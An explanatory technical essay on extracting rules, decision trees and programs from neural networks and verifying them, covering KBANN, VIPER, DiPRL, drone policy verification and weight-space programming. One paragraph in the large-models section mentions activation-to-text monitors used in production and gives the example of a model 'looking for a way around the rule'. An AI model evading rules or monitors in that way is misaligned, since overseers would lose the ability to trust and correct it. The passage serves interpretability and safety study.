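KBANN combined insertion and extraction in a cycle in which an expert supplies rules, training corrects them, and the expert reads the corrected version. Comparing the rules before and after training shows what changed. In the driving example, an exact extraction reveals the new exception for red lights, but an extraction that ignores small weights returns the original rule, wrongly suggesting that nothing changed. Getting the same rule back is evidence that training left it unchanged only if the extraction was precise enough to detect a difference.

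In 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (*From MLPs to Logic*) trained a network to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, turned the tree's paths into 14 rules and compiled these into a second network whose layers carry out the logical operations. Finally, they removed rules that contributed little or did harm.

| Version | Breast cancer, accuracy | Diabetes, accuracy |
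|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| All extracted rules | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.72 (31 rules) |
| Selected rules | 0.92 (4 rules) | 0.73 (8 rules) |

Alsowail and colleagues note that converting the network to a tree is approximate, while converting the tree to rules is exact. They define fidelity as the measure for the approximate step but publish no figure for it. Judging from the accuracies on the breast cancer data, it could be anywhere between 86 and 98 per cent. The original network is wrong on 6 per cent of cases and the four rules on 8 per cent. Because there are only two possible answers, the network and the rules disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. That happens on 2 per cent of cases if their errors overlap as much as possible, and on 14 per cent if the errors never overlap.

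The selection also favours rules that predict the diagnosis well rather than rules that match the original network. This makes sense if the rules will replace the network, but it makes them a less reliable description of it. Alsowail and colleagues say that the compiled network cannot make a prediction outside its rules, but this guarantee does not apply to the original network.

Łukasiewicz networks avoid the approximate step because their neurons are logical operations. Łukasiewicz logic uses truth values between 0 and 1. It defines "not x" as 1 − x, "x or y" as min(1, x + y), and "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1). *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses neurons with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and outputs clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A neuron with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 computes "and" when its bias is 1 − p and "or" when its bias is n, and in both cases it negates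 the inputs with weight −1.

Three such neurons can express the rule that the driving neuron learned:

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W: 1, C: −1 | 1 | wet road, or no car close behind |
| B | R: 1, A: 1 | −1 | red light and A |
| S | P: 1, B: 1 | 0 | pedestrian or B |

For A, the total is W − C + 1 = W + (1 − C), which is the definition of "W or not C". The formula and the network are the same function, so fidelity is 100 per cent, even on inputs unlike the training data.

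The difficulty is training a network whose weights end up as whole numbers. Leandro compares three methods on six small datasets. The clearest success was on MONK-3, a standard test of classifying imaginary robots. In one run, training took six iterations and produced the formula "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour", which was right for 97.2 per cent of the test cases. But the same method averaged only 71.4 per cent over ten runs. On breast cancer data, it never reached whole-number weights. The other two methods always did, but they usually produced formulas that need some approximation or networks that give the same answer for every case.

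Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8 per cent on MONK-3 to noisy labels, but the standard MONK-3 test set has no noise. Its true rule has two clauses. A robot qualifies if its body isn't octagonal and its jacket isn't blue, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. If the formula refers to octagonal bodies and blue jackets, as its accuracy suggests, it contains only the first clause. The second clause changes the answer for 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8 per cent. The formula would then perfectly describe a network that had learned only the first clause.

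### Large models

Huang and colleagues decompiled single-task transformers with at most four layers. They think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the model's training data are so varied, but they think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

Engineers may be able to save work by studying a smaller model that solves a task in the same way as a larger one. Sun and Toneva test whether two models do this without needing to know the algorithm. They alter parts of each model that don't affect the task, then check whether one model's internal representations are as similar to the other model's as to those of its own altered versions. On a task that requires working out which of two people receives something, models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and models from different families scored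 0.13. The results suggest that an analysis of Pythia-160M, a small language model, would also apply on this task to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than ten times larger, but they don't show that the two models agree on every input.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team would focus on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. An early example is *Activation Oracles*, listed in December 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site. Researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. According to Lindsey's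 update, tools that translate activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

A sentence such as "the model is looking for a way around the rule" is easier to understand than a program with thousands of lines, but it has no exact truth conditions. A verifier can't check it, and nobody can run it on new inputs to measure its fidelity. But people can use it to predict the model's behaviour on inputs they haven't seen, and count how often they are right. The people predicting should see only the text, as in the blind back-translation of specifications.

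## Replacing a trained policy with a decision tree or program

An engineer who has extracted a decision tree from a trained policy can run the tree instead of the network. Proofs about the tree then apply directly to the running system, provided they rest on an accurate model of the environment. An engineer who keeps the network, usually because it performs better, has to hope that the proofs carry over to it, and every difference between the tree and the network weakens the case that they do.

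Policies are harder to imitate than classifiers because each decision affects what the agent observes next. If the tree steers the agent slightly too far left, the agent's next position may be one that the network's training never covered.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed a procedure called VIPER to produce trees small enough to verify. It needs the trained network and two estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the network afterwards. V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start. The procedure is:

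1. Run the network several times, and record each state and the network's action.
2. Give each recorded state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the reward that the worst possible action would lose there.
3. Draw a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Run the tree and record the states it reaches, but label each one with the action the network would have taken.
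5. Add these to the earlier records and repeat from step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 matters because a network that drives well stays in the middle of its lane, so its recordings contain no examples of recovering from the edge. A tree trained only on those recordings may drift to the edge after a small error and then act arbitrarily. Running the tree reveals the positions it ends up in, and the network's labels for those positions provide the missing examples of how to get back.

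The weights focus the tree's limited size on states where a bad action would lose the most value. On an empty road, V might be 100 and the worst action might still lead to a value of 99, so the state has a weight of 1. If a pedestrian has just stepped out, V might still be 100 but the worst action might lead to 0. That state has a weight of 100, so VIPER samples it 100 times as often.

An example adapted from Bastani and colleagues shows why counting how often a tree's actions match the policy's isn't enough to judge the tree. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end is worth 300 points, the right end is worth 299.5 and the left end is worth nothing. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A tree that always walks left matches this policy everywhere except at the door but scores 0, while a tree that always walks right differs from it at nearly every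 step but scores 299.5.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed one with 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on the lost reward, but the proof requires a convex loss function. Decision trees don't have one, so for them the method is a heuristic.

### What a proof about the tree covers

Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on a simplified version of Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The network played 50 perfect games, and so did a tree with 31 nodes. A solver then found a losing position for the tree that those games had not revealed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not fail in this case, so the translation had introduced the error.

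The researchers added one node to the tree to choose a safer action in that region. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, as long as the ball's speed stays within stated limits. Engineers can rely on this proof if they run the repaired tree, but not if they run the network, which Bastani and colleagues note may have losing positions of its own.

Some policies don't fit into a small tree. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) ran VIPER with trees of at most six levels. The trees matched the networks on a simple balancing task, but averaged 164 points on a moon-landing task, compared with 283 for the networks. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) describes this as a general weakness of extraction, since a tree that approximates the network poorly also performs poorly.

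### Small disagreements over many steps

Suppose a tree and a network agree on 97.9 per cent of decisions and a flight lasts 200 steps. The average flight then contains 4.2 disagreements. If the disagreements are independent, about 1.4 per cent of flights (0.979²⁰⁰) contain none. For 99 per cent of flights to contain none, the tree and the network would have to agree on about 99.995 per cent of decisions.

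The fidelity bound for single decisions weakens in the same way. Until their first disagreement, the tree and the network behave identically, so the network can fail where the tree succeeds only if they disagree at some point. With H steps and a disagreement rate of ε, this gives

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H · ε.

Here H · ε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless.

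This doesn't mean the network is unsafe. Many disagreements are harmless, for example when one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Disagreements may also cluster in a few flights. But a single disagreement can cause a crash if only one action would have prevented it.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports an extreme case. A small network steers a simulated taxi that must complete two jobs and, until then, must never have a passenger aboard with its fuel below 4 units. One version of the network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states, yet met the requirement with probability 1. Edits raised the share to 98.4 per cent but reduced the probability to 0. This can happen because the share includes states the taxi never reaches, while one wrong choice on its actual route can be enough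 to break the requirement.

### Verifying trees for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to make proofs about decision trees also apply to the neural networks the trees were distilled from. Their simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. The main experiment used five drones.

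Trees that received the same 14 numbers as the networks had a fidelity of only 78.2 per cent. The researchers therefore designed 50 features. Features for positions and distances raised fidelity to 89.4 per cent, adding message features raised it to 94.7, and adding task-state features raised it to 97.9. These trees had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 decision nodes each. Increasing the depth to 20 raised fidelity to 98.3 per cent, but the trees then had about 4,200 nodes each and took 71 per cent longer to process.

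A program then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in models with random events. PRISM required whole-number conditions, so "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. Farooq and Iqbal wrote 18 requirements in a temporal logic that, unlike LTL, can set limits on probabilities. The model met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated flights. The table shows the safety requirements and the two requirements that the model did not meet.

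| Requirement | Limit | PRISM model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not reported |
| Team stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | not reported |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
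| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | not reported |

The networks did slightly better than the model on each of the three safety requirements measured on them, by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about flights like the simulated ones, which start from random positions, but there is no proof that the networks are safe. Deadlock and connection were not measured on the networks.

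The proof doesn't fully cover the trees either. In the PRISM model, a drone occasionally takes a random action instead of the tree's, to represent uncertainty in the tree. PRISM also examines only two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistics from 1,000 recorded flights. The sum of the collision probabilities of all pairs is a valid upper limit for the team only if the figure for each pair is correct. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they have no guaranteed limits. For seven drones, they estimate that errors in the statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points. They say this would leave the collision probability well below 1 per cent, although 1.68 points alone is more than that.

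They attribute the close match on safety to the fact that only 7 per cent of disagreements between trees and networks occurred when drones were within two cells of each other. These disagreements make up about 0.15 per cent of all decisions. If drones are that close in 1 per cent of decisions, the trees disagree with the networks in about 15 per cent of those, so the figure is reassuring only if close encounters are common.

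Two of the results also appear inconsistent. The model met the requirement that the drones capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70 per cent, but it reached only 43.8 per cent on the requirement that they capture all targets within 200 steps. Every flight has three targets and a 200-step limit, so these should be the same event. At least one formula or result must therefore differ from its description, which is a reason to check specifications against each other before relying on a count such as 16 out of 18.

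### Cutting a mixture of programs down to one

Engineers can also train a program directly instead of extracting it from a network. For example, Hu and colleagues found this policy for balancing a pole on a cart, which gets the maximum score:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*speed - 6.6*angle - 2.3*turn_rate > 0:
    left
else:
    right
```

Gradient descent can adjust the numerical parameters in such a program, but it can't move in small steps between programs with different numbers of branches. An earlier method, π-PRL, therefore trains a weighted mixture of programs and keeps the most probable one at the end.

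Suppose a mixture of programs drives a car, with 40 per cent of the weight on "drive on", 35 per cent on "if there is a pedestrian, stop, else drive on", and 25 per cent on a longer program that stops for both pedestrians and red lights. The mixture stops for a pedestrian 60 per cent of the time, but its most probable single program, "drive on", never stops.

Hu and colleagues derive a limit on the reward lost in this step. Let m be the total weight of the deleted programs, Δ the largest difference in expected future reward between what the engineer keeps and what is deleted, and γ the discount factor. Then

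|change in total reward| ≤ Δ · m / (1 − γ).

In the car example, m is 0.6. DiPRL, Hu and colleagues' method, reduces m during training by penalising the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. Since m is never larger than the entropy H, the loss is at most Δ · H / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an entropy of 0.004 limits the loss to 0.4Δ. The penalty starts small because a mixture that settles on one program too early may settle on a poor one.

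The table gives average scores over three training runs. In DoorKey an agent has to get through a locked door, and the other two tasks involve simulated robots.

| Task | π-PRL mixture | Cut to one program | After more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

More training after the cut did not repair the damage on the two robot tasks, because the remaining program had too few branches. DiPRL avoided the collapse but scored lower than the mixture on Ant CrossMaze.

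The bound also leaves out a change in how the program branches. During training, the program partly follows both branches when a condition is near its threshold, for example 52 per cent "if" and 48 per cent "else", whereas the final program follows only one.

### Pruning and the average score

Even a correct tree may be too large for people to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their program counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited ones, and runs the smaller tree to measure its average reward. It accepts the edit only if that average stays above a threshold, which they call a non-inferiority test.

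The threshold depends on the previous tree and the original. Suppose the original averages 200 points, each edit may lower the average by up to 5 per cent of that, and the floor is 80 per cent. The first edit must leave at least 190 points. If it leaves exactly 190, the next must leave at least 180, and so on down to 160. The text sets the threshold at the higher of the step limit (here, 10 points below the previous tree) and the floor, but the published pseudo-code uses the lower. A program written from the pseudo-code could let the reward keep falling below 160.

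A test on average reward would probably miss a lost constraint. Suppose a branch for emergency braking matters in one run out of a thousand, and removing it lowers the score by 100 points in that run. The average falls by 0.1 points, far less than the 10 points allowed. If scores typically vary by 100 points between runs, detecting that drop would take about four million runs. The same problem arises with the drones, which lose 1 point for a collision and gain 100 for completing the mission. A tenfold increase in collisions, from 0.3 to 3 per cent of flights, would lower their average by only about 0.03 points.

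Pruning makes this worse by starting with the least visited branches, which include those for emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are essential, but their test protects only those that noticeably affect the average reward. They did not check any safety property. An engineer could do so by running a verifier after each edit and rejecting any edit that breaks the property, regardless of its effect on the reward. Verification can take seconds for small trees, as it did for simplified Pong.

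### Writing or learning the program as weights

Some researchers try to avoid a separate translation by using the network itself as the program. In weight-space programming, a language model writes a network's weights directly from a description of the task. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), MIT researchers introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026.

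Gross explains how weights can express exact rules. Since ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the difference relu(f − 3) − relu(f − 4) is 1 if the whole number f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can test whether the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel, and another neuron can combine several such tests with "and". The test is exact only for whole numbers, since 3.5 units would give 0.5.

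Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had GPT-6 Astra write networks for the video game Breakout. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two language models each translated it back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Such a network is much easier to read than a trained one because it started as a program. However, Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as much as its Python programs. At classifying handwritten digits, for which no short program exists, they were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network.

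Translation can also go wrong when a language model writes a network's weights. Of the 67 answers Gross got from one language model, 32 had the wrong number of weights or layers, and in 14 others the network's actions differed from the intended ones. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that language models cannot distinguish impossible edits from difficult ones, so an engineer cannot assume that the new weights a model returns do what was asked.

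Gross therefore checks the network itself, so no result has to carry over from a surrogate. The tool Storm runs the network in every state it can reach and calculates the probability that it meets the requirement. This was feasible because the largest environment had only 16,496 states. The result covers only the stated requirement. All six taxi networks written for two jobs completed both with probability 1, but when Gross added a third job, two of them never completed it.

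Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, train networks whose structure allows a program to extract an exact formula. Another program then tries to prove that this formula is equivalent to the intended rule for inputs of any size. This succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks. Two networks that made no errors on the test data had learned a wrong rule. They were supposed to recognise points in a graph that have a certain number of outgoing connections, but they also required some point in the graph to be a colour other than red. A graph with only red points exposed the mistake.

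A separate experiment replaced the full proof with weaker checks. One check tested only some properties of the intended rule and accepted all 20 networks trained with its feedback, although 12 were wrong. The full proof avoids such errors, but someone must first write the intended rule correctly as a formula. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, as many verifiers do.
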